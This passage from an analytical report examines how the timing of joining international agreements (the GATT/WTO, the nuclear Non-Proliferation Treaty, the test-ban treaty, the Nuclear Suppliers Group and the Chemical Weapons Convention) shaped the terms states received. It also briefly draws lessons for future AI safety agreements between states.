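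The founders had joined on very different terms. Davis and Wilf point out that India and Brazil, which joined in 1948, remained staunchly protectionist. Many of the WTO's original members still have no ceiling on a good share of their tariffs, while countries that joined later have ceilings on almost all of theirs. This is the clearest statistical support for the idea that early joiners get exemptions. But the founders' advantage came partly from rules that were looser for everyone in 1948, and partly from never having to face a working party.

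Davis and Wilf calculate that China's trade by 2001 might have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989. They apply an average effect of membership to China year after year, so the figure is best read as an illustration. Still, it suggests that China may have lost as much from the delay as from the terms.

### What easy entry was worth

States do not always gain from an exemption. In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) sort members into those that joined in the GATT's first years, former colonies that got in almost automatically, and countries that went through a rigorous accession. Some took days to join and changed nothing, while others took more than a decade and had to open their markets considerably.

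Allee and Scalera used data on all countries from 1950 to 2006 and found that those that liberalised most in order to join saw the largest increases in trade, especially in the first years of membership. Those that did little or nothing to join saw no increase. Their *Description of Variables in the Dataset* lists several measures of rigour, including the length of the talks, the size of the working party, and the number of questions its members asked and of paragraphs of commitments. It also lists the change in the average tariff between the year of application and the year after joining.

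That last measure captures reforms made during accession, but it cannot show whether the government would have made them anyway. A government that already wants to open its economy may find a long list of demands easier to accept. Tang and Wei (2009) paid explicit attention to this bias and studied income instead of trade. They reached a similar result, finding that accession tended to raise income only in countries that went through rigorous procedures. Jakubik, Brotto and Piermartini (2021) summarise the estimated effect as an economy about 20 percent larger for countries that made commitments, and no gain for former colonies that entered without them.

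Easy entry therefore suited governments that valued their freedom to protect local industry, because they got that freedom and a seat. It gave very little to governments that wanted more trade or an outside commitment to help them overcome opponents of reform at home.

Joining early is also different from joining on easy terms. The founders of the GATT negotiated tariff cuts with one another before it took effect, and the trade effects measured in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* became statistically undetectable only as more countries joined. The countries that gained least from joining were those that neither bargained at the start nor reformed later.

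How a study defines joining affects its results. Davis and Wilf attribute a well-known dispute over whether the GATT increased trade to differences in this definition. Rose (2004) counted formal members and found little effect. Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz (2007) counted every state that took part in the system, including those that were not formal members, and found a positive effect. So some states got the benefits of the agreement without formally joining it.

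### Political friends enter sooner

Most explanations of who joins the trade system start from trade, but Davis and Wilf tested whether politics better explains when countries join. For 144 countries between 1948 and 2014, they recorded when each became free to apply and when it applied. Almost a quarter of all countries applied in the first year they could and 45 percent within five years, while some waited decades.

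Davis and Wilf used a Cox model to estimate how different characteristics changed the application rate among countries that had not yet applied. Each extra point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with a rate about 6 percent higher, so a country ten points more democratic applied at a rate roughly 74 percent higher. Each additional ally among the members was also associated with a rate about 6 percent higher. Countries that voted more like the United States at the United Nations applied sooner too. The estimated chance of having applied in the first year was 23 percentage points higher for countries in the top quarter on this measure than for those in the bottom quarter. Trade with existing members had no consistent relationship with when countries applied.

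Members also finished talks sooner with applicants that shared their politics. Among 80 countries that had to negotiate, democracies and countries that voted with the United States finished faster, although the evidence for democracy was weaker. Alliances made no clear difference to the length of talks, perhaps because many allies were founders or former colonies and never had to negotiate.

South Korea joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) late and made few concessions because the United States, the most powerful member, wanted it in. It joined in 1967, nearly two decades after the founders, with high tariffs and export subsidies. The working party on its accession met only three times, and the United States dropped its demand for concessions on cars. By contrast, when Iran applied to join the GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization, in 1996, the United States blocked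 even the creation of a working party until 2005, when it agreed to allow one as an incentive in nuclear talks.

Davis and Wilf deal with selection in two ways. They focus on the date of application instead of the date of entry, because countries change their policies during the talks. China's trade, for example, grew from 25 to 43 percent of its economy between its application and its entry. They also look separately at former colonies of members, which could join the GATT without negotiating. Since those governments had no reason to fear harsh demands, differences in their timing should reflect how much they wanted to join. Politically aligned former colonies still joined sooner. Davis and Wilf acknowledge that their data cannot prove cause and effect.

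*Trade, institutions, and the timing of GATT/WTO accession in post-colonial states* (Copelovitch and Ohls 2012) also studies former colonies. According to Davis and Wilf, Copelovitch and Ohls argue that heavier trade with members makes membership more valuable, and they found that trade's effect on when a country joined depended on how democratic the country was and how much of its trade other trade agreements already covered. Davis and Wilf could not reproduce those patterns in their full sample. Trade may matter more when countries can join almost without conditions, as former colonies could, than when members can first demand political or economic concessions, but these two studies alone cannot establish that.

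### Who joined the nuclear treaty, and when

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every state without nuclear weapons the same basic obligation, so researchers cannot compare the terms different states received, as they do with trade agreements. Instead, they study which states ratified quickly.

*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) models how a treaty's founders recruit other states. A single offer to everyone is easy to negotiate, but if it is generous enough to win over a reluctant state, it gives all the others more than they need to join. Separate deals avoid this but take more work. In Verdier's model, the founders offer a standard treaty to states with little to give up, add private incentives for states with more to give up, and exclude and sometimes punish those that would need too large an incentive. Mexico, Peru, Senegal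 and Morocco were among the states that ratified quickly on the treaty's terms alone.

Verdier tested this with Cox models of ratification. The version with the largest sample covers 157 countries, 151 of which ratified.

| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Long-running rivalry with another state | −41% |
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | +71% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, an alliance of American states | −57% |
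| Higher income per person (by one standard deviation) | −35% |
| Larger population (by one standard deviation) | −23% |
| Years 1991–2002 | +131% |

If a state without a rival had a 10 percent chance of ratifying in a given year, an otherwise similar state with a rival would have had about a 6 percent chance. Rich and populous states, which could more easily afford a bomb, also took longer to ratify. The total number of members made no noticeable difference, although there was weak evidence that states ratified faster once their neighbours had. A government whose rival has not joined may therefore stay out even if many distant states are members.

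These results need some caution. In Verdier's first model, neither the security risks nor the guarantees had a statistically significant effect. They became significant after Verdier added a separate control for the Rio Pact, whose members were slow to join for reasons Verdier cannot readily explain. The estimates also don't show that any state earned a guarantee by holding out. Many of the guarantees came from alliances older than the treaty, such as NATO, so the estimates are better evidence that protected states gave up little by joining.

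*The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) describes an earlier study by Way and Sasikumar (2004) that considered a similar mix of motives. That study looked at whether a defence pact matters more in a dangerous region, and at how industrial development combines with high energy needs. O'Mahoney's archival evidence exposes a gap in this kind of work. Italy, Japan and South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and 1976, after Canada and the United States put the three countries' nuclear supplies in doubt. Way and Sasikumar, Verdier and several others attribute South Korea's decision to the United States, while O'Mahoney attributes it to Canadian threats.

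A study that records only superpower guarantees would miss Canada's role and any changes in how hard suppliers were willing to push. O'Mahoney thinks missing those changes can lead researchers to credit the wrong cause. Successful threats are also hard to detect because a government that ratifies for fear of losing its fuel keeps the fuel, so the trade records don't show that the supply was ever at risk. This may help explain why, as O'Mahoney reports, Fuhrmann (2009) found that treaty members were on average no more likely than others to receive peaceful nuclear technology.

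Selection bias makes it especially hard to tell whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed states' behaviour, because the states that ratified first were often those least interested in a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for this by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties in general, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If they are right, the treaty changed some states' behaviour as well as attracting states that already had little interest in a bomb. But a government's general inclination to join treaties is an imperfect guide to its secret plans for a bomb, so some of the bias may remain.

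*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) groups the explanations for joining into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics. Herzog concludes that more research is needed to decide between them, and that several causes probably operate at once.

### From trade rules to safety rules

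The finding that latecomers face harsher terms depends on members having something to withhold. A country outside the WTO has less secure access to markets while it waits, so members can be patient. A country outside an AI safety agreement can often free-ride, so it has less reason to accept harsh terms. Members also have more reason to want it to join, because a careless laboratory abroad could harm them too.

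Pelc's result might even reverse in such an agreement. WTO members demanded most from applicants with valuable markets because they wanted access to those markets. Members of a safety agreement would mainly want a state with advanced laboratories or chipmaking equipment to accept the rules, and might offer concessions in return. But if the agreement also controlled access to chips or the best models, members could demand concessions for entry, much as WTO members do. Many AI declarations involve no entry negotiations, so members have no chance to demand any.

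The link Allee and Scalera found between hard entry and large gains is less likely to carry over to AI agreements. A country that cuts its own tariffs usually gets cheaper imports whatever others do, whereas much of the benefit of strict AI testing goes to people in other countries. The testing country would still gain some safety at home, and perhaps better inspectors, but the trade data don't show how much.

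The link between political alignment and early entry seems the finding most likely to apply to AI agreements. It held even in a trade organisation, and states under superpower protection tended to ratify the nuclear treaty early. A middle power close to the leading members of an AI agreement would probably lose little by joining late, as South Korea did in 1967. A government those members distrust has more reason to join while entry is still open to all, if it can get in.

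The nuclear treaty is a closer parallel to AI than trade is, because it combined a shared benefit with supplies that some members could cut off. Verdier notes that fewer countries joined between 1977 and 1991, when nuclear suppliers stopped coordinating their export controls, and that more joined after the suppliers rebuilt those controls. The Cold War ended at about the same time, so the figures don't show how much of the increase came from stricter controls and how much from a safer world.

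## Case histories: nuclear agreements

Diplomatic papers are more useful than membership records for studying the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they show what governments asked for, when they asked and what they got.

### Writing the treaty, 1965 to 1968

The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty talks in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, and settled most of the text in private. Mexico, Sweden, India, Brazil, Italy and Romania had seats on the committee, but West Germany, Japan and Switzerland did not. In August 1967 the two chairs presented a joint draft with no end date and no article on disarmament. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) recounts from the Soviet side how other governments tried to change the treaty, with mixed results.

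| What they wanted | Who wanted it | What the final text contained |
|---|---|---|
| A duty on nuclear states to promote peaceful nuclear energy elsewhere | Mexico | A promise to "facilitate" exchanges |
| Negotiations on a list of disarmament measures | Mexico | A promise to negotiate, without the list |
| Concrete disarmament measures within five years | Romania | Nothing |
| A limited duration | Italy, West Germany, Switzerland | Twenty-five years, then a majority vote on how long to extend it |
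| Regular review conferences | Japan, Sweden, Romania, Italy | One after five years, then more if a majority asked |
| Sixty ratifications before entry into force | Mexico | Forty, plus the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain |
| Freedom to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering | Argentina, Brazil | A ban, with a promise to share any benefits |

The superpowers made concessions because they needed other governments to sign. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, quotes American officials who saw a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" among non-nuclear states. The officials worried that support would be weak in West Germany, India and Japan unless the nuclear states took on obligations too. In September 1967 Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed that each nuclear state negotiate in good faith on a test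 ban, an end to weapons production and the destruction of stockpiles. The American and Soviet co-chairs of the talks kept the promise to negotiate but dropped his list of specific measures. Sweden later persuaded them to add the word "nuclear" before "disarmament" and to call for an end to the arms race "at an early date".

*Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) reports that Sweden and India each proposed a package deal for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tying the non-nuclear states' promises to specific measures by the nuclear states, such as a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain answered that this would make a treaty impossible. Sweden dropped the demand late in the talks and then won its amendments, while India held to it and rejected the treaty. The superpowers probably accepted Sweden's wording because it required little of them.

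The Acronym Institute takes a harsher view, that the superpowers imposed a disarmament article far weaker than most non-nuclear states wanted. That fairly describes what the article requires, but Mexico and its allies did change the treaty, because the superpowers' own drafts had put disarmament only in the preamble. They could not make the disarmament obligation effective, and later meetings have not done so either. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear states worked together in New York to remove specific commitments from the draft outcome. The conference failed anyway, mainly over Iran, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

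A seat on the committee helped a government shape the text, but West Germany influenced it without one. It wanted a treaty of short duration and worked closely with Italy, which proposed amendments in Geneva. Its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, also wrote to Washington to propose a five-year renewal period. The chairs adopted none of Italy's wording, but they abandoned their plan for a permanent treaty and settled on 25 years. They had good reason to listen to West Germany. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told colleagues that the treaty would have meaning only if West Germany and states with similar industry joined it. Few other governments outside the committee could have expected the same attention.

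The limit on the treaty's duration only postponed the decision on whether to make it permanent. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. France, China and Argentina had all joined within the previous four years, and they had the same say in that decision as the founders.

### Signing early and ratifying late

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning accounts and inspections that check whether anyone is diverting nuclear material to weapons. It left the details to later agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so a government that ratified in 1968 accepted inspections before their terms were settled.

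West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969 but said in writing that it would not ratify until the IAEA had reached a satisfactory agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear body that already inspected plants in its member states. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces the statement, which said that inspectors should follow nuclear material at certain strategic points, leave Euratom's role intact and not burden non-nuclear states with unfair costs. Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands tied their ratifications to the same negotiation. Japan signed in February 1970 and said it would watch whether its inspection terms were as good as Euratom's.

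In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee to write standard terms, open to states that had not ratified or even signed the treaty. Ungerer, who represented West Germany in Vienna, writes in *safeguards* that states that had already ratified and had little nuclear industry wanted to finish quickly, because the treaty set deadlines for concluding their own agreements, while the industrial states that had not ratified could take their time. After 82 sessions, the committee decided that inspectors would normally visit only agreed strategic points, with a cap on inspection effort. The IAEA would request only the minimum information it needed and keep commercial secrets confidential, and a state could refuse a particular inspector.

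Ungerer had an obvious interest in calling the committee's work a success, but the link to delay is plausible. He argues that failure would have impeded, if not prevented, ratification in several countries, and everyone on the committee knew which ones. The threat of delay mattered because these countries had reactors. A country without any could have delayed for just as long without anyone redesigning the inspections. Fischer, an IAEA official, notes in *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement* that the agreement signed with Euratom in April 1973 would cover more than half of the nuclear power plants in states without nuclear weapons.

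Most of the terms the holdouts won went to every other state as well. The Euratom agreement used the same standard provisions, including the limits on inspection, as the forty or so agreements the IAEA had already negotiated with others. Finland and Austria, which had ratified in 1969 and were the first to agree their terms, got those limits without holding out. The only special part of the Euratom agreement was the IAEA's commitment to coordinate its visits with Euratom's inspectors and, where possible, to do its work by observing theirs.

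The Japan Times (2012), drawing on declassified papers, reports that in 1969 Japan initially wanted equality with the nuclear states, which did not have to accept inspections. The United States resisted, and Japan asked for the same treatment as Euratom instead. By November 1973 it had an agreement in principle to be inspected by the same methods and as much as Euratom, provided it organised a national system of nuclear accounts. Waiting seems to have helped Japan, because it could use a precedent that did not exist when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although a country with a smaller nuclear industry might not have obtained the same terms.

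The United States and Britain offered to open their civilian nuclear plants to inspection, so that companies in non-nuclear states would not face a burden their competitors escaped. This concession is often credited to the delay that followed West Germany's 1969 statement, but the delay cannot have produced it, because the statement already mentions the offer.

Once the inspection terms were settled, further delay brought mostly problems. Italy asked for a waiver to let the Euratom agreement apply to it without ratification, but its partners refused. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Canada and the United States raised doubts about future supplies, as the previous section described. O'Mahoney shows that Canada told Italy it would consider a uranium deal only after Italy had ratified, and that American officials recommended linking loans for Italian power stations to the treaty. This pressure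 does not explain West Germany's decision, because its parliament had approved ratification before the Indian test. West Germany and Italy both ratified on 2 May 1975.

Japan waited another year to ratify. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center, 1975), an internal foreign ministry paper, explains why officials thought this unwise. The United States supplied most of Japan's enriched uranium and had said it would favour treaty members in technical cooperation. Japan had pressed for review conferences, but it could not take a full part in the first, due in May 1975, unless it ratified. The paper also dismisses the idea that Japan could use its freedom to build a bomb as a bargaining chip, since hardly anyone believed it would build one. Japan ratified in June 1976, more than a year after the conference.

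Japan did not delay ratification solely to bargain for better terms, though the dates alone could suggest that it did. O'Mahoney found that President Nixon told Prime Minister Sato in January 1972 that Japan "might take its time", to keep potential enemies worried. Opponents of ratification in Tokyo later used reports of this advice to argue that Washington did not want Japan to ratify.

### Five nuclear states and a date

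The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a bomb before 1 January 1967. France had first tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could still join as nuclear-weapon states in 1992. The treaty let them keep their weapons for the time being and did not require them to accept inspections.

In August 1967, the two chairs proposed a cutoff date that had already passed so that no more states could become legal nuclear powers by rushing to test. The date included every state that had tested, so France and China would not have to disarm before joining. France stayed away from the debate but announced that it would behave exactly like a member. It lost little by waiting. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that France could become one of the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold its official documents, if it joined.

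India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974, more than seven years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off for nuclear status. It can join only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons. It would also have been a non-nuclear state if it had joined in 1968. South Africa could not have gained nuclear status by joining in a different year either. It secretly built several bombs but never tested one, then dismantled them and joined as a non-nuclear state.

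Changing the 1967 cutoff date would require an amendment, which Timerbaev describes the drafters as having made hard to pass. A majority of members must approve, including all five nuclear states and every member that has a seat on the IAEA's Board at the time. China alone could therefore stop India from becoming a sixth recognised nuclear power. Because of a Romanian proposal, even an approved amendment would bind only the states that ratified it. France and China owe their status to the nuclear weapons they already had in 1967, but by joining, even late, they also gained a veto over any state that later wanted the same exemption.

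### India outside the treaty

India had security reasons to refuse to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* quotes American papers from the 1960s that described India as having "China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines". By refusing, India kept the freedom to build a bomb, but its civilian nuclear industry suffered as a result.

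Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, ended its nuclear cooperation with India. In 1978 the US Congress barred most nuclear exports to non-nuclear states that did not open all their facilities to inspection. The United States stopped supplying fuel to the Tarapur power station near Mumbai a few years later, although France took over the supply. Exporting countries also began to coordinate their rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1992 made inspection of all facilities a condition for major sales. When India tested again in 1998, the United States and Japan imposed wider economic sanctions, and Washington lifted most of its own within about three years. The limits on nuclear trade lasted longer. India has little high-quality uranium, and by 2008 many of its reactors were running below capacity for lack of fuel.

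On 6 September 2008 the suppliers' group made an exception that let its members sell fuel and reactors to India for civilian plants under IAEA inspection, even though India's military plants stayed closed to inspectors. In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept a stronger inspection protocol, follow the group's export rules and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. A non-nuclear member of the treaty has to open all its nuclear material to inspection to get the same trade. India could therefore keep its nuclear weapons and still buy fuel, which no state that had joined on non-nuclear terms could do.

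India received a waiver after forty years outside the treaty, but Pakistan and Israel stayed outside for just as long and neither received one. India had a much larger market than either, and an American government that wanted it as a partner in Asia spent three years pressing other suppliers to agree. It also had a better record than Pakistan, where the scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling weapons technology abroad. According to Carnegie Endowment (2016), some members of the suppliers' group thought India "too big and important to ignore", while others thought an exception would betray the treaty and had little to do with preventing proliferation. Neither side treated the length of India's wait as a reason to reward it. Waiting helped only because India kept its weapons programme until the country had become valuable enough for others to overlook the programme.

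The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 waiver gave India no say in the group's decisions. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on selling equipment to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, making membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty one of the conditions. India, still not a member of the group, objected that this took back part of what it had received in 2008. It applied to join the group in 2016.

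The Hindu reported that at the group's meeting in Seoul that June, China tried to prevent any discussion of India's application, while Brazil and Turkey wanted members to agree on general criteria first. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand also objected. According to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*, the group decided only to keep discussing how states outside the treaty might take part. Because members decide by consensus, any one of them can keep an applicant out. India joined the group that controls missile exports that same month; China is not a member of that group.

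The order of entry matters because Pakistan also applied in 2016. If India entered first, it could use the same consensus rule to block Pakistan permanently. A member worried about this has a reason to insist on criteria that cover both. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, found both applications still undecided. In January 2026, the Indian research centre CAPSS (2026) still listed Chinese opposition, resistance from some European states and the consensus rule as India's main obstacles. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) issued its latest guidelines through the IAEA in April. India has promised to follow such guidelines but has no vote on their content.

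India's exclusion from the Nuclear Suppliers Group is the clearest penalty for lateness in its nuclear history, though lateness is only part of the cause. If India had applied before China joined in 2004, some members would still have opposed admitting a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India would not have needed to persuade China, a powerful rival.

### China, Argentina and Brazil as late suppliers

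China joined the suppliers' group almost thirty years after the group's first meetings. By then, China had helped Pakistan build one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second. Since Pakistan does not open all its facilities to inspection, the group's rules would normally forbid new sales. China later announced two further reactors at the same site and said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them. The United States disagreed, because China had not mentioned those reactors when it joined. China built them anyway, and both were running by 2017.

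Contracts signed before a rule takes effect are often exempt from it, so a state that plans to join late can secure exemptions by signing contracts first. Early members can also use older contracts this way. Russia, a founding member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, used a 1988 agreement with India to justify building reactors at Kudankulam after the 1992 rule took effect. Russia and China both relied on the date of the contract and the absence of any penalty. The group's guidelines are voluntary, and no member was prepared to punish China over two power stations. A smaller supplier that made the same claim might have met a firmer response.

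In June 1968, Mexico's representative at the United Nations, Alfonso García Robles, reported that Argentina and Brazil saw value in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but would not support it while it banned peaceful nuclear explosions (García Robles 1968, *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*). The superpowers had accepted some other Latin American changes to the text but kept the ban. Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the treaty, and under military governments each built an enrichment plant that international inspectors could not visit.

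After civilian governments took over in the 1980s, Argentina and Brazil began to open their nuclear facilities to each other. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. They then signed a single agreement with the IAEA that covered all their nuclear material. Both countries joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina joined the group in 1994 and the treaty in 1995, and Brazil joined the group in 1996 and the treaty in 1998.

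Argentina and Brazil never obtained the right to peaceful nuclear explosions, which had lost its appeal anyway, but they did obtain a role for their own inspectors, much as the Euratom states had. They also benefited from their seats in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2011, when the group made the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement, a condition for buying enrichment technology. The group accepted a regional inspection system as a temporary substitute. Brazil had refused the protocol, and the drafters had in mind ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency. India, which was not a member of the group, could only protest against the same set of changes.

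ABACC, the joint inspection agency of Brazil and Argentina, owed more to the end of military rule and of the two countries' rivalry than to any bargain with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their long delay in joining the treaty may also have helped, since two early members with standard IAEA inspections might never have built the agency, but it left both countries with years of restricted nuclear trade. The date of joining explains little by itself, as a comparison of Brazil and India shows. Brazil joined the treaty in the same year that India tested five more bombs. Brazil was admitted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it had opened its facilities to inspection, whereas India remains outside because it has kept some of its facilities closed.

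### The test-ban treaty's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gave India a different sort of power, because the treaty cannot take effect until 44 listed states, including India, have all ratified it. These are the states that took part in the final Geneva negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors, so they include almost every country that might be able to build a bomb. Britain, China and Russia insisted on a condition of this kind because they did not want to stop testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test.

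India had supported a test ban for decades but wanted it tied to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, much like the package deal it had sought in the 1960s. It also objected to being on the list of 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, since it had already said it would not sign. The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text in August 1996. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India had been in the talks from the start, but its veto delayed adoption by only a few weeks. Thirty years later, the treaty still cannot enter into force without India's ratification.

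By staying out of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, India kept its legal freedom to test, which it used in May 1998. It did not get a disarmament timetable, and no one has given it an inducement to sign, partly because its signature would not bring the treaty into force. NOACSS's *Non-Proliferation at a glance* lists eight states whose required ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification in 2023. A holdout can demand large concessions if it is the only one left. When eight others are also missing, a state that ratifies gives up its freedom to test without bringing the treaty into force.

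The testing moratorium that India announced after its 1998 tests was one of the promises behind its 2008 waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India got credit for this restraint without accepting the permanent legal ban or on-site inspections of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But that credit, like the rest of the waiver, depended on American support. Pakistan got nothing comparable, though it has also stopped testing and is also among the states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect.

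The treaty has some influence even though it is not in force. Flatoff and Kimball report that at the 2026 review conference, the United States tried to remove language supporting the treaty from the draft outcome, but most other states wanted it and kept it in. The draft also praised the network of monitoring stations already operating under the treaty. States that ratified early have helped build that network and strengthen the expectation that states will not test nuclear weapons. India benefits from both, as a free rider would.

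### Who sits on the IAEA's Board

The IAEA's Board of Governors is the closest thing the nuclear system has to an enforcement body. It approves safeguards agreements, decides whether a state has broken one, and can report the state to the UN Security Council. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced state in any of the eight world regions not represented among those ten. These states usually fill 13 of the Board's 35 seats. The IAEA's full membership elects the rest for two-year terms.

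A state does not need to belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to sit on the IAEA Board of Governors. India has been on the Board since the agency began in 1957, so it has spent decades judging whether other countries comply with inspections that it refused for itself. In September 2005 it voted with the United States to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, two months after Washington had offered India nuclear cooperation. China joined the IAEA only in 1984, but its nuclear technology earned it a designated seat that same year, which most founding members had not gained in 27 years of membership.

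India also owes its seat partly to its early role in drafting the rules. It was one of twelve countries that negotiated the agency's founding statute in 1956, and they agreed on a regional rule that guaranteed a place to the most advanced state in South Asia. India would not have ranked among the world's ten most advanced states at the time. The seat is perhaps the clearest example in this history of an advantage gained by joining early, because the rule has protected India through two rounds of nuclear tests and every later dispute about the treaty.

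South Africa's case shows that a reserved seat is safe only while the other members are willing to apply the rule that reserves it. South Africa had also helped to negotiate the statute and held the designated seat for Africa. In 1977 the Board gave that seat to Egypt, although South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry, because most members would no longer accept the apartheid government.

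Early members of the treaty do not get gentler enforcement either. Iran ratified in 1970, before the treaty entered into force and six years before Japan. Burr notes that the United States accepted Japan's right to extract plutonium from used fuel in a 1988 agreement, while the 2015 nuclear deal tightly limited the same activity in Iran. In June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. At the 2026 review conference, Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, but it could not get the final draft to condemn the attacks, even though Israel had never joined the treaty.

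## Case histories: chemical weapons, missiles and landmines

In the nuclear agreements, a state's bombs and reactors usually mattered more than the date it joined. The effect of timing is clearer in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposed specific losses on any state that missed the founding date.

### The deadline of 29 April 1997

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have under international inspection. It was to take effect 180 days after 65 states had ratified it. Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty, it did not require particular states to ratify, so the two countries with the largest stockpiles, Russia and the United States, could not block it. The 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996. In *ACDA Director Remarks on CWC*, Holum (1997), the head of the US arms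 control agency, pointed out that the treaty would now take effect with or without his country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention had been before the US Senate for more than three years when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright testified in April 1997 about the consequences of missing the date. In testimony reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), she said the United States would lose its seat on the treaty's Executive Council for at least a year, while the Council helped draft the rules of enforcement. It would also miss the first sessions of the new inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and lose the right to help run and conduct inspections. American chemical companies would face the treaty's limits on trade with countries outside it, which Holum said could cost up to $600 million in exports.

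The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, called the deadline artificial because the United States could ratify at any later time, which was legally correct. The trade argument was also less urgent than it seemed. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the automatic cut-off of trade in chemicals with military uses to May 2000, so a state could join almost three years late and still avoid it.

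To secure the Council seat and the inspectors' jobs, the United States had to ratify before the treaty took effect. Holum said that China had completed its own approval but would not deposit its ratification until the United States did, and that Russia would probably wait too. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, and the United States and China both deposited their ratifications the next day, four days before the treaty took effect. Ratifications rose from 68 in mid-February to 87 by the deadline. The deadline seems to have led many governments to ratify sooner, although some would presumably have ratified that spring anyway.

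### Russia arrives six months late

Russia ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 5 November 1997, and its membership began thirty days later. The Arms Control Association's *Russia and Iran Join CWC; Membership Total Reaches 104* describes the disadvantages of the delay. Members met from 1 to 5 December to discuss, among other things, how much a state should pay for inspections on its own territory, a primary concern for Russia, but Russia could vote only on the last day. It also had no seat on the Executive Council, and no Russians had worked for the OPCW during its first six months.

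Most of these losses were temporary. At the same December meeting, members elected Russia and Iran to two-year terms on the Council starting in May 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Hold 2nd Conference; Membership Reaches 106 States*. Russia was off the Council for just over a year, about as long as Albright had predicted for the United States. The seat was valuable because the Council can, by a three-quarters vote, stop a "challenge inspection", a short-notice visit to a site in one member state at another's request.

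Members also set a precedent that December by approving the first two conversions of former weapons plants to peaceful use, one in California and one in Britain. Russia also had plants to convert but could only ask that the policy be "rational". At the same meeting, members lowered the cap on any one member's share of the budget to 25 percent. The United States had been paying about 27 percent. These decisions suited the United States, which had joined in time, but as the largest contributor it might have won the same reduction a year later.

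Russia joined late without losing foreign aid, because other countries wanted its 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons destroyed whether or not it had ratified. Russian officials estimated that destroying them would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, and the Russian parliament approved the treaty on the understanding that foreigners would pay about a fifth of that, or $1 billion or more. By then the United States had allocated roughly $194 million, including money for former production plants, and Germany had contributed about $20 million.

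Help with destroying Russia's chemical weapons became less reliable after Russia joined. Tucker reports in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that the US Congress cut all $125 million intended for a Russian plant to destroy nerve agents, largely because members saw the stockpile as more of an environmental problem for Russia than a threat to the United States. Congress later resumed the funding. A government that expects to be paid for joining has reason to get the money, or at least a binding payment schedule, before it ratifies.

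### Exemptions written at home

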